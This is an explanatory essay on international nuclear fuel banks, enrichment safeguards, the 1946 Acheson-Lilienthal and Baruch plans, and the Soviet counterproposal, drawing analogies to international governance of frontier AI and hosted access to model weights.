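# International Nuclear Fuel Banks and Development Authorities, and Their Lessons for Sharing Advanced AI

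## Reactor fuel, enrichment and the idea of international control

An international nuclear fuel bank is a reserve of uranium fuel from which a country can buy if its usual supplier cuts it off. A development authority would go much further. It would be an international body that owns and runs the dangerous nuclear plants itself, instead of inspecting plants that governments own. Both ideas are decades old. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority to the United Nations, but the plan failed as the Cold War set in. Today's arrangements are more modest. The main one is a store of fuel in Kazakhstan that belongs to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check that nobody uses it to make weapons. In the 2020s, some writers have taken up the same designs for artificial intelligence.

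All the nuclear schemes respond to the fact that a plant making uranium fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb.

### From the mine to the reactor

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, and most reactors need fuel with a higher proportion of it than natural uranium contains. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, as Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, so enrichment plants have to separate them by their difference in mass.

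*The nuclear fuel cycle*, from the U.S. Energy Information Administration, describes how uranium ore becomes reactor fuel. A mill grinds the ore and extracts a concentrate called yellowcake, typically one to four pounds per ton of ore. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas when heated. An enrichment plant then raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3% and 5%. A fabrication plant forms the enriched material into ceramic pellets, stacks them in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. Operators replace about a third of a reactor's core every 12 to 24 months, so a country whose supplier stops delivering can usually run its reactor until the next refuelling. This gives the country some time to obtain fuel from a reserve held abroad.

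Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, which mining, conversion and fabrication leave unchanged. A modern plant feeds uranium, as a gas, into centrifuges whose rotors turn 50,000 times a minute or more. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine has such a small effect, engineers link hundreds or thousands of them into a cascade. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) has less than 20% uranium-235, and nearly all commercial fuel sits at 3% to 5%, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Anything at 20% or above is highly enriched uranium (HEU). Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%, which the same kind of centrifuge can produce.

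Plutonium provides a second route to a bomb. Inside a running reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and becomes plutonium-239, which stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste. A reprocessing plant dissolves that fuel and separates the plutonium, which can then be used in weapons. Some countries reprocess fuel for civil reasons and mix the plutonium with uranium to make new fuel, a practice that the IAEA describes in its *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), written by an expert group that the agency's director general had convened, judged reprocessing technology better known and more conventional than enrichment. Holdren calls reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. Both can be true, because the chemical process is familiar but workers must run it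 behind heavy shielding. Fuel banks deal in uranium, so most of their history is about enrichment.

### Measuring the work of enrichment

Buyers pay for enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The unit rests on a value function, which assigns a number to uranium according to how well sorted it is:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of uranium-235. The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the material approaches either pure isotope. The work a plant does is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in. Out come the product (P) and a depleted remainder, the tails (T); in goes the feed (F):

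SWU = P·V(xₚ) + T·V(xₜ) − F·V(x_f)

The quantity of feed follows from the fact that no uranium-235 disappears on the way: F/P = (xₚ − xₜ) / (x_f − xₜ).

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of LEU at 4.95% from natural uranium at 0.711% and leaves 0.25% in the tails. It needs (4.95 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25), or about 10.2 kg of feed, and it discards 9.2 kg. The three values are 2.66 for the product, 5.96 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed, and the sum comes to about 7.8 SWU. The same formulas give the cost of going on to weapons grade:

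| Starting material | Product (1 kg) | Feed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 4.95% LEU | 10.2 kg | 7.8 SWU |
| Natural uranium | 90% HEU | 195 kg | 208 SWU |
| 4.95% LEU | 90% HEU | 19.1 kg | 59 SWU |

Producing the 19.1 kg of LEU in the last row takes about 149 SWU, or 72% of the 208 SWU needed for the whole process. The share is this high because, as the feed column shows, going from 195 kg of natural uranium to 19 kg of LEU removes most of the unwanted uranium-238, leaving only 18 kg to remove. The share varies somewhat with the assumptions. Holdren gets 71% with 5% fuel, 0.3% tails and a 93% product. The IAEA's expert group put it at six-tenths for 3.5% fuel and nine-tenths for the 20% material that some research reactors use.

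A weapon needs far less enrichment work than a power reactor, and this matters for policy. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb. For HEU, that is 25 kg of contained uranium-235, or about 27.8 kg of metal at 90% (VCDNP, *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications*, 2024). Producing this from LEU takes about 1,600 SWU, while Holdren estimates that one large reactor needs about 146,000 SWU of enrichment every year. In theory, then, a plant built to serve a single reactor could turn LEU into enough HEU for a bomb in about four days, using less than 3% of a year's fuel. In practice, operators would have to rearrange their cascades first, and the expert group estimated that an established plant would need a few months. Either way, a country that builds an enrichment plant for fuel is most of the way to being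 able to make a weapon, whatever its original intent.

### What the treaty permits

The rules for such plants come mainly from the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article II commits every other party not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires these parties to accept IAEA safeguards, which are the accounting, inspections and monitoring the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Article VI also commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament.

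The treaty does not mention enrichment. It is usually read as allowing a country to enrich as much as it likes, so long as the purpose is peaceful and inspectors have access. Article X lets any party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. World Politics Review's *International Nuclear Fuel Banks, the Pros and Cons* pointed out in 2009 that a state can therefore build enrichment plants as a member in good standing, withdraw lawfully and use them for bombs, which specialists call breakout. North Korea kept its facilities when it left the treaty.

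The IAEA's expert group considered a binding rule that would confine enrichment to multinational plants, and concluded that this would change the bargain in Article IV. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept the rule only if it applied to every country and came with further disarmament. Lawrence Scheinman, who advised the group, recalled in the Arms Control Association's *Equal Opportunity* that many of the group's members feared an unfair arrangement could unravel the whole regime. This is why most later schemes were voluntary.

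### What inspectors can find

Safeguards work best on material that a government has declared. At a centrifuge plant licensed for fuel-grade enrichment, inspectors measure what enters and leaves, and they may enter the cascade hall at short notice. They take swabs there because microscopic particles show whether anyone has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. They aim to visit often enough that nobody can remove a "significant quantity" of material between inspections, and the frequency depends partly on funding. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kg for plutonium, whereas the U.S. Department of Energy uses 4 kg. Adopting the lower figure would require about twice as many inspections, and the IAEA is chronically short of funds.

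Undeclared plants are a harder problem. The expert group noted that the centrifuges needed to make one bomb's worth of HEU would fit in a good-sized office conference room. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large clandestine programme alongside its declared one. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the agency more information and access to more places. The protocol has helped, but slowly. The IAEA reported that 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements in 2024 also had the protocol in force. For 75 of those 137, the agency could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, while for another 61 it could conclude this only about declared material. In 2026 the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, again gave 75 as the number of states where the conclusion covered all nuclear material.

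Inspectors can lose track of even declared material if a government denies them access. They visited Iranian sites almost daily until June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants and Iran stopped admitting inspectors to them. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that it could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. By November it still could not verify where 440.9 kg of HEU was, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also had not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's remedy was to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, which its board did in September, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran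 to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

And no measurement can establish what a government intends to do in five years' time with a plant that is in perfect order today.

### Fear of a cut-off

Most countries with reactors buy enrichment abroad, and the market usually serves them well. The expert group cited a Finnish power plant that, within two years, had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. But enrichment is concentrated among a few suppliers, and Russia alone provides about 44% of the world's enrichment services, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Suppliers also attach consent rights, or "flags", to what they sell, such as a veto over its transfer to anyone else. The group saw a real risk that a supplier state might withhold fuel to gain leverage in a dispute unrelated to weapons.

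A government with that worry has a legitimate reason to build its own plant. It may also want national prestige or industrial spin-offs, or be short of foreign currency. But a government that wants the option of building weapons can give the same reasons and build the same centrifuges. Iran shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell the two apart. Its one power reactor, at Bushehr, needs around 150,000 SWU a year, and Russia supplies the fuel. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran's own centrifuges could deliver an estimated 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year. That was too little for the reactor, but Holdren calculates that even the lower figure could theoretically have yielded enough material for about six simple bombs a year. He thinks a mixture of motives is most likely, including insurance against a Russian cut-off.

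An assurance of supply is any arrangement meant to convince a country that nobody will withhold its fuel for political reasons. If the assurance is credible, the country no longer needs to enrich uranium to secure its fuel supply, and it is harder to publicly use that need as a pretext for a weapons program. The assurance does not address the desire to enrich for prestige. The expert group also conceded that a country determined to get the bomb might turn down even a very lucrative alternative.

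### Four ways to share the fuel cycle

The most radical arrangement is international ownership, in which a world body would own and manage the dangerous plants and national governments would have none. The American officials who proposed it in 1946 believed that inspecting national plants would never be an adequate safeguard. Under international ownership, no government would have a national plant it could lawfully seize, but governments would have to surrender sovereignty in a way that no major power has yet accepted.

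A physical reserve leaves the existing plants with their owners and sets aside a stock of LEU for emergencies. A bank of finished fuel assemblies would help few customers, because assemblies fit only the reactor they were made for. Uranium hexafluoride suits almost every customer and keeps for years, but it is the most convenient form for further enrichment. Rauf (2015) describes two such reserves, one that Russia set up at Angarsk in 2010 and the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan. How useful a reserve is depends heavily on who may release the fuel and whether the original suppliers' conditions still apply to it.

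A legal guarantee does not require a separate stock of fuel. Suppliers or their governments promise to deliver if another supplier fails for political reasons, and the IAEA could judge whether the conditions are met. Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance, which took effect in 2011, is a guarantee between governments. Such promises are cheap and cause little disruption to the market. Their weakness, as the expert group observed, is that the uranium stays in the countries that anxious customers trust least.

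In a shared plant, several countries jointly own an enrichment business. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco this way, and all three have access to its centrifuge technology. In Eurodif, France's partners contributed money and received enriched uranium, but France kept the technology. Partners have a stronger claim on the output than ordinary customers, and multinational staff would find it hard to overlook misuse. Know-how can leak to the partners, a risk the Eurodif model limits by withholding the technology from them.

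### The comparison with advanced AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it with large amounts of compute (specialised chips and machine time) to produce a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model remotely. This is called hosted access, and it lets the developer monitor, limit or end their use.

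People compare nuclear technology and AI because both serve civil and military purposes and a few countries lead in each. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) examined the IAEA and four other security arrangements for lessons that might apply to AI. They found that the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart both offer help with peaceful applications as an inducement to join, and they suggest that an AI agreement could share safe applications in the same way. Some proposals they cite go further and call for a joint international project to develop advanced AI, which is much closer to the 1946 idea. Like a buyer of reactor fuel, a country that relies on hosted access to a frontier model gets the benefits without the means to produce it, and a foreign supplier can cut it off. The materials are less alike, since a reactor uses up its fuel, while anyone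 who obtains a model's weights can copy them almost for free.

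## The 1946 design for an Atomic Development Authority

The American plan for international ownership took about seven weeks to write. On 7 January 1946 the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study how the new United Nations might control atomic energy. The other members were Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had advised the president on wartime science; General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project that built the bomb; and John McCloy, a former Assistant Secretary of War. The committee gave the work to a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer, chaired the board. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was its only physicist and the plan's main author. The other three were company executives: Chester Barnard of New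 Jersey Bell Telephone, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric.

The board first met on 23 January, toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and finished its report on 16 March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) soon became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. Byrnes published it on 28 March as a basis for discussion, not as American policy. Some proposals for international AI bodies still use it as their model.

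### Proposals made during the war

International control had advocates before the bomb existed. Early in 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged the American and British governments to consult their allies about it, and in July he sent a memorandum. In a letter reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he explained that early talks might create the confidence needed for later cooperation. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr was certain the alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war, expected an arms race, and thought control would work only in a very open world.

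That September, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea. Their agreement, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) (Tube Alloys was the project's British code name), kept the work secret and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. Bush was appalled that the president had settled the matter without his American advisers (*Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, 1944). Within days, Bush and Conant sent the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, their own proposal for an international office to oversee a free exchange of scientific information. Its staff could enter laboratories and military sites in every country.

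Most people who thought about the problem in 1945, including Lilienthal's board, began with a scheme of openness and inspection. The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that they were at first preoccupied with making inspection provide security, but moved away from that approach because of the facts.

### Why inspection alone would fail

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* bases its argument on the overlap between making reactor fuel and making bomb material. If a treaty banned bombs but let every country run its own plants, only each government's promise would keep it from using those plants to make bombs. The report argues that this would require more trust than rival governments could have in each other. A bomb is most useful as a surprise, so each government would fear that another was secretly building one, and that fear would be a strong reason to start a secret programme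 of its own.

Inspection would also take a lot of work, because no single checkpoint between the mine and the weapon was reliable enough and inspectors would have to cover them all. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant, the type then running at Oak Ridge. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably even students, were working. Companies would see foreigners prying into their trade secrets, and the board expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone. Officials would sometimes obstruct or bribe inspectors, or be accused of it, and every such incident would become a dispute between governments.

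The board also doubted that able people would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined Prohibition squads to enforce the American ban on alcohol. Weak staff would be a serious problem in so new a field, because nobody can search for a process without knowing the principle behind it, and an agency that only policed would fall behind the people it was policing.

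This argument has held up in part. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report and the Baruch Plan* (2021), a set of course notes from Nuclear Policy 101, points out that today's rules let countries enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection, the combination the board rejected. The IAEA has found competent inspectors and kept such a system going for decades. The board was therefore too pessimistic in predicting that it would break down at the outset, but the problem of intentions remains.

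### Ownership as the alarm

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the dangerous activities outright. The consultants called inspection vital, and this arrangement would make it easier. If only the Authority may mine uranium, an inspector who finds a national mine doesn't need to ask what the ore is for, because the opening of the mine is itself a "red light". Similarly, a national reactor that makes plutonium would be illegal whatever its purpose, whereas under an inspection treaty its owner could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was for electricity. The Authority's ownership would also reduce rivalry between governments, since they could no longer lawfully compete in these fields.

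*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives the Authority powers far beyond policing. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, survey the world for more, and run the mines and refineries. It would build and operate the enrichment plants and the plutonium-producing reactors. It would also do research, including on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a material or process thought harmless turned out to be dangerous. It would keep title to all the fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) and lease it to governments for licensed uses.

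The lease would give the Authority a right of entry. The board imagined that the Authority's engineers would see what went on at a licensed reactor while visiting to give technical advice. The board wanted systematic inspection only for raw materials. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant at a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might ask the government to admit the Authority's staff.

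The plan depended on uranium being a bottleneck. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explained that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. Geologists believed that rich ores formed only under very special conditions, which would limit the area to be watched. The board wanted arrangements that would hold for "the next decade or two", but even that proved optimistic. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that prospectors soon found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. The board also did not expect nuclear fusion on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded its first hydrogen device in 1952. That second error would have done less harm to the plan, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb, and so uranium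 or plutonium, to ignite it.

The plan's warning signs would work only if someone detected them. The board thought a secret programme, from mine to bomb, would be too large to hide. The enrichment plants of the day were enormous and used huge amounts of power. The board thought this would probably always be so, but noted that it was "not a law of nature". That caution was wise, because a small centrifuge plant might go unnoticed.

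### The dangerous and the safe

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed giving the Authority control over only dangerous activities, because a total monopoly would cause so much resentment that countries might stop supporting it. The report classified activities by what they made physically possible. An activity is dangerous if it solves, or with small alterations could solve, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. An activity is safe if, with very little supervision, it cannot contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intend.

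| Activity | The board's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine | Safe | They add nothing to a weapons programme |
| Running small research reactors on denatured fuel | Safe | They hold too little material and make too little more |
| Running power reactors on denatured fuel | Safe, with supervision | Turning the fuel into a few bombs might take two or three years |
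| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Every bomb begins with these materials |
| Enriching uranium | Dangerous | It can produce bomb material directly |
| Making plutonium in reactors and extracting it | Dangerous | It can produce bomb material directly |
| Researching atomic explosives | Dangerous | It turns the material into a weapon |

The safe activities depended on the dangerous ones, because safe power reactors would burn fuel that only the Authority's plants could make. Those plants would also produce a great deal of usable heat in the process. The board calculated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one. If nuclear power grew large, the Authority would therefore own about half of it.

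The consultants wrote that the boundary "will not stay fixed" as the science advanced, and that nobody should trust an agency unable to redraw it. The boundary they drew needed correction within two weeks of publication.

### Denatured fuel

Denaturing fissile material means mixing in another isotope of the same element that makes it unsuitable for bombs but leaves it usable in a reactor. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate the isotopes. For uranium-235, the natural choice is uranium-238, so denatured uranium is roughly what people now call LEU. For plutonium, it is the heavier isotopes plutonium-240 and plutonium-242, which build up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time.

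The board wrote that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material, and that finding one would take a major scientific effort. It added that future developments might change this. Readers paid more attention to the assurance than to this caveat, and Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan.

Groves then called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Thomas, and the Department of State (1946) released their correction on 9 April. A country would probably need one to three years to remove the denaturant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs if it had to build the separation plant first, but only some months if it already had one. In some cases, denaturing would weaken a bomb without preventing its construction. The scientists still expected denaturing to help, but only in combination with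 other measures.

Denaturing was a weaker safeguard for plutonium. The heavier isotopes emit neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, which would have ruined a bomb as simple as the one dropped on Nagasaki. Weapons designers had thought of ways around this before the first test in 1945, and according to Nuclear Policy 101, tests in the late 1940s proved they worked. A bomb made with plutonium from ordinary power reactors can yield several kilotons or more. In 1972, Wu observed that nobody had yet demonstrated denaturing in practice.

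The idea was sounder for uranium. LEU will not explode, and a country without an enrichment plant can do little to make it usable in a bomb, although a country with one gets the long head start described earlier. The board said that safe power reactors would make no new fissile material as long as nobody added uranium or thorium to them. But if the denaturant is uranium-238, some of it will turn into plutonium in the reactor, a problem the board did not address. The plan still offered some protection, because extracting that plutonium takes a separation plant and only the Authority could lawfully own one.

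### Plants in many countries

Every Authority plant would stand on some country's territory, and the board did not think guards could defend it against that country's army. It expected even a United Nations force to be little more than a token. The Authority would instead protect against seizure by spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries, on a pattern probably fixed in its charter. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others could turn to those on theirs. In 1946 Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, so other countries could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own. Countries would therefore be chosen to host production plants on strategic grounds, although each host could choose the site and would receive the electricity or steam.

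The seizure would also serve as a warning. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that a year or more would then pass before the offender had enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. To preserve this delay, the Authority would keep its stocks small, denature or dilute them where it could, and design its plants to be hard to convert.

The April statement makes a full year look doubtful. The scientists allowed only some months where a separation plant was already running, as it would be for a government that had just seized one. That government would still need a working weapon design, which in 1946 was a real obstacle for everyone except the Americans and perhaps the British. The obstacle would shrink as knowledge spread, partly through the plan itself.

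The arrangement also favoured countries that hosted Authority plants. If another country seized the plants on its territory, a country without any would have nothing to seize in response and would depend on a neighbour that did. According to Nuclear Policy 101, the states most threatened would use the plants in their region to arm themselves, and others would be expected to go to war. The plan would therefore have left the major powers able to build bombs, all about equally far from a first bomb, and with some warning if any of them started to build one.

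### Staff, money and oversight

The Authority was to recruit from many countries and give weight to geographical balance. The board counted on the development work to attract scientists who would never join a police force. This is the board's best answer in the report to its own complaint about inspectors. The same people would design the plants and monitor them. They could choose an enrichment method because it was easy to audit, or leave an ore deposit unmined because it would be hard to audit.

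The consultants mostly listed questions about money. They did not say who would pay to set up the Authority, how it would compensate mine owners, or what it would charge for power. They suggested that countries might bid for the licensed power reactors. Countries with plenty of coal, oil or water power would bid less than those without, so the reactors would go where they were most useful. However, a poor country that badly needed the electricity could still be outbid.

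Some organ of the United Nations, "perhaps the Security Council itself", would supervise the Authority, much as committees of Congress supervise American agencies.

### Handing over the monopoly

In their first draft, the consultants wrote almost nothing about how to move from an American monopoly to international ownership, except that a survey of raw materials must come first. Acheson's committee insisted on more. Wu recounts that Bush was worried because American forces were demobilising rapidly, and if the United States gave up the bomb in one step, the Soviet Union would be left with the larger army. Groves wanted the stages spelled out as explicitly as possible. The consultants feared that a timetable would signal distrust of the Soviet Union and make the plan look like an American product, but they concluded that somebody else would write the section if they refused.

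The section they wrote separates what the plan itself requires from what governments could negotiate. Control of raw materials had to come first. Almost everything else was open, including the dates on which Oak Ridge, Hanford, Los Alamos and the existing bombs would change hands or shut down. Acheson (1946), in the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s covering letter, set out four points at which the United States would have to share knowledge:

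1. During the negotiations, other governments would need enough theory to judge whether the plan could work.
2. When the Authority came into being, it would need most of the remaining science, but not the practical know-how.
3. When it began industrial production, it would need the know-how too.
4. When it took over research on explosives, at the very end, it would need the design of the bomb.

Acheson's committee estimated that the information disclosed in the first step might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five. The board considered this acceptable because much of the information was already public and a committee of Manhattan Project scientists had recommended releasing the rest sooner or later, even without a treaty. How much the United States stood to lose depended on how long its monopoly would last anyway. Wu reports that in 1945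 Bush and Conant had estimated that the Soviet Union would need three to four years to build a bomb, while Groves thought 20 more likely. The monopoly ended with the Soviet test in 1949, about three and a half years after the board finished its work.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* promised that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed halfway, because its plants would remain in the country throughout and its engineers would have experience running them.

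### Enforcement, votes and the bomb in the meantime

The consultants said nothing about punishment. Conant had advised them that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and they assumed that a serious violation would probably mean war. Acheson and Conant both described the plan as a "warning device", and Lilienthal accepted the description, reasoning that absolute security was unattainable. This position is defensible, but a warning is only as useful as other governments' willingness to act on it. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, found the plan inadequate and added penalties that no veto could block, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first.

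The board also did not settle who would govern the Authority. The report proposed the Security Council as a possible overseer, but each permanent member could veto the Council's decisions on security, and the report did not explain what would happen when the Authority accused one of them. It also left open who could move an activity from the safe list to the dangerous one. The consultants listed the member governments, a United Nations organ and the Authority's own staff as candidates, and called the problem difficult. By then a country might have built an industry on the activity, which would give it a strong reason to oppose the change.

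Conant and Groves both complained that the first draft played down inspection too much, and Conant considered free movement for inspectors essential. Even the opening survey would have sent foreign geologists across the Soviet Union, one of the most closed countries in the world. When McCloy wondered whether the plan might open up the country, Acheson replied that an atomic agreement could not resolve the basic political conflict.

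The United States would keep its bombs for the time being. Acheson's letter states that the plan did not require it to stop making them when negotiations began, or even when the Authority started work. It would have to stop "at some stage", which the American government would choose in light of the world situation. This protected Washington against bad faith, but Moscow would have had to open its uranium deposits to the Authority at the start, with no date set for the end of American bomb production.

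## The Baruch Plan negotiations, 1946 to 1949

In March 1946, the month the consultants finished their report, President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The General Assembly had set up this twelve-member body in January to propose ways of controlling atomic energy and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Baruch was a financier who had advised Presidents Wilson and Roosevelt. Truman picked him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies these years for lessons about AI and other new technologies.

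Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, and Truman let him shape the policy. Baruch chose friends and associates as advisers, and few of them knew much about atomic energy. According to a State Department note on Leahy's reply, Baruch wrote in May to seven senior commanders, including Leahy, Eisenhower and MacArthur, to ask how to control the atom and even how to outlaw war.

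### What Baruch changed

Baruch's speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 kept the international Authority that was central to the earlier design, and mainly added punishment for violations. Baruch listed five offences: illegally holding or using a bomb, illegally holding or separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" but left the penalties to the treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe read the plan as allowing even an atomic attack on a violator.

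Baruch wanted no veto in atomic cases, because any of the Security Council's five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could have used it to block a penalty against itself. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

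Baruch kept the consultants' rule that controls came first. Once the control system was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how. This was more definite than Acheson's letter, but the condition was harder to meet because governments now had to agree on punishments too. Meanwhile, one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to collect complete information on the world's uranium and thorium.

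Zaidi and Dafoe also say that Baruch shifted mining and refining to private industry. His speech is vaguer, putting raw materials under the Authority's "dominion" and letting the form of control vary by deposit. Even that made a national mine a weaker warning sign than under the original plan, where it would have been a "red light."

### Why Acheson and Lilienthal objected

Acheson thought that Baruch had confused a treaty between great powers with a criminal code. Ross, an adviser to the American delegation, recorded Acheson's reasoning in *Memorandum of Conversation* after a three-hour talk in November 1946. Acheson reasoned that the Soviet Union was the only likely violator that worried Americans, and no marshal or sheriff could arrest it. If it broke the treaty, countries would quickly divide into two blocs of roughly equal strength and go to war, which was the situation they already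 faced without a treaty. He called the talk of enforcement "paper talk". He accepted that the treaty needed some enforcement system but did not want anyone to rely on it heavily. Lilienthal, whose board had settled for a plan that could only give warning, shared the objection.

That September, Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said publicly that if a country broke the treaty, the other signatories could act against it, even by declaring war, and no veto could stop them.

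Baruch's position had some merit. A formal UN decision might have helped smaller countries take sides, and the Senate might have rejected a treaty without penalties. But he was asking Moscow to give up its main protection in a Security Council where the United States and its allies had the majority. In exchange, he offered penalties that nobody could impose on a great power without going to war with it.

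### The Gromyko Plan and the problem of sequence

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered on 19 June with a proposed treaty banning atomic weapons, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). All parties would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing stocks within three months. They would have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, according to a press report from the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (National Library of New Zealand). Each country would punish violators on its own territory. Gromyko also proposed two UN committees, one to exchange scientific information and the other to ensure that countries complied. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto.

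Gromyko said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*). The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, was unconvinced. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal* reports that he listed earlier bans that had failed, including those on poisoning wells and on dum-dum bullets. Thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, and the major powers still built up great stocks of such weapons. But these powers mostly did not use gas against each other in the Second World War, so a bare promise may discourage use, though it does little to stop countries from arming.

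The two plans put the same steps in nearly opposite orders:

| Stage | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium in every country, while the United States keeps its bombs and can make more | All parties ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months |
| Next | The Authority takes control of raw materials and dangerous plants, stage by stage | Each country passes its own penalties within six months |
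| Last | The United States stops making bombs, disposes of its stock and hands over its know-how | UN committees work out supervision and the exchange of information, subject to the veto |
| Side at risk meanwhile | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its deposits and plants to a country that still has the bomb | The United States, which has given up its bombs and cannot check for a secret Soviet programme |

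Zaidi and Dafoe call the order of steps in Baruch's plan a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey with all its bombs and knowledge of where Soviet uranium was. Wallace had told Truman much the same in July. The Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its nuclear progress and of its ore, and the plan required it to give up both at the start.

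The American risk was also real, though smaller than it looks in the table. Gromyko's treaty would have destroyed bombs but left the United States with its plants and engineers, so it could have rearmed faster than anyone else. It also had only about seven bombs to lose at the end of 1946. The IAEA's history of the deadlock argues that the Americans had too few bombs to hide a significant number. But Washington counted on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe.

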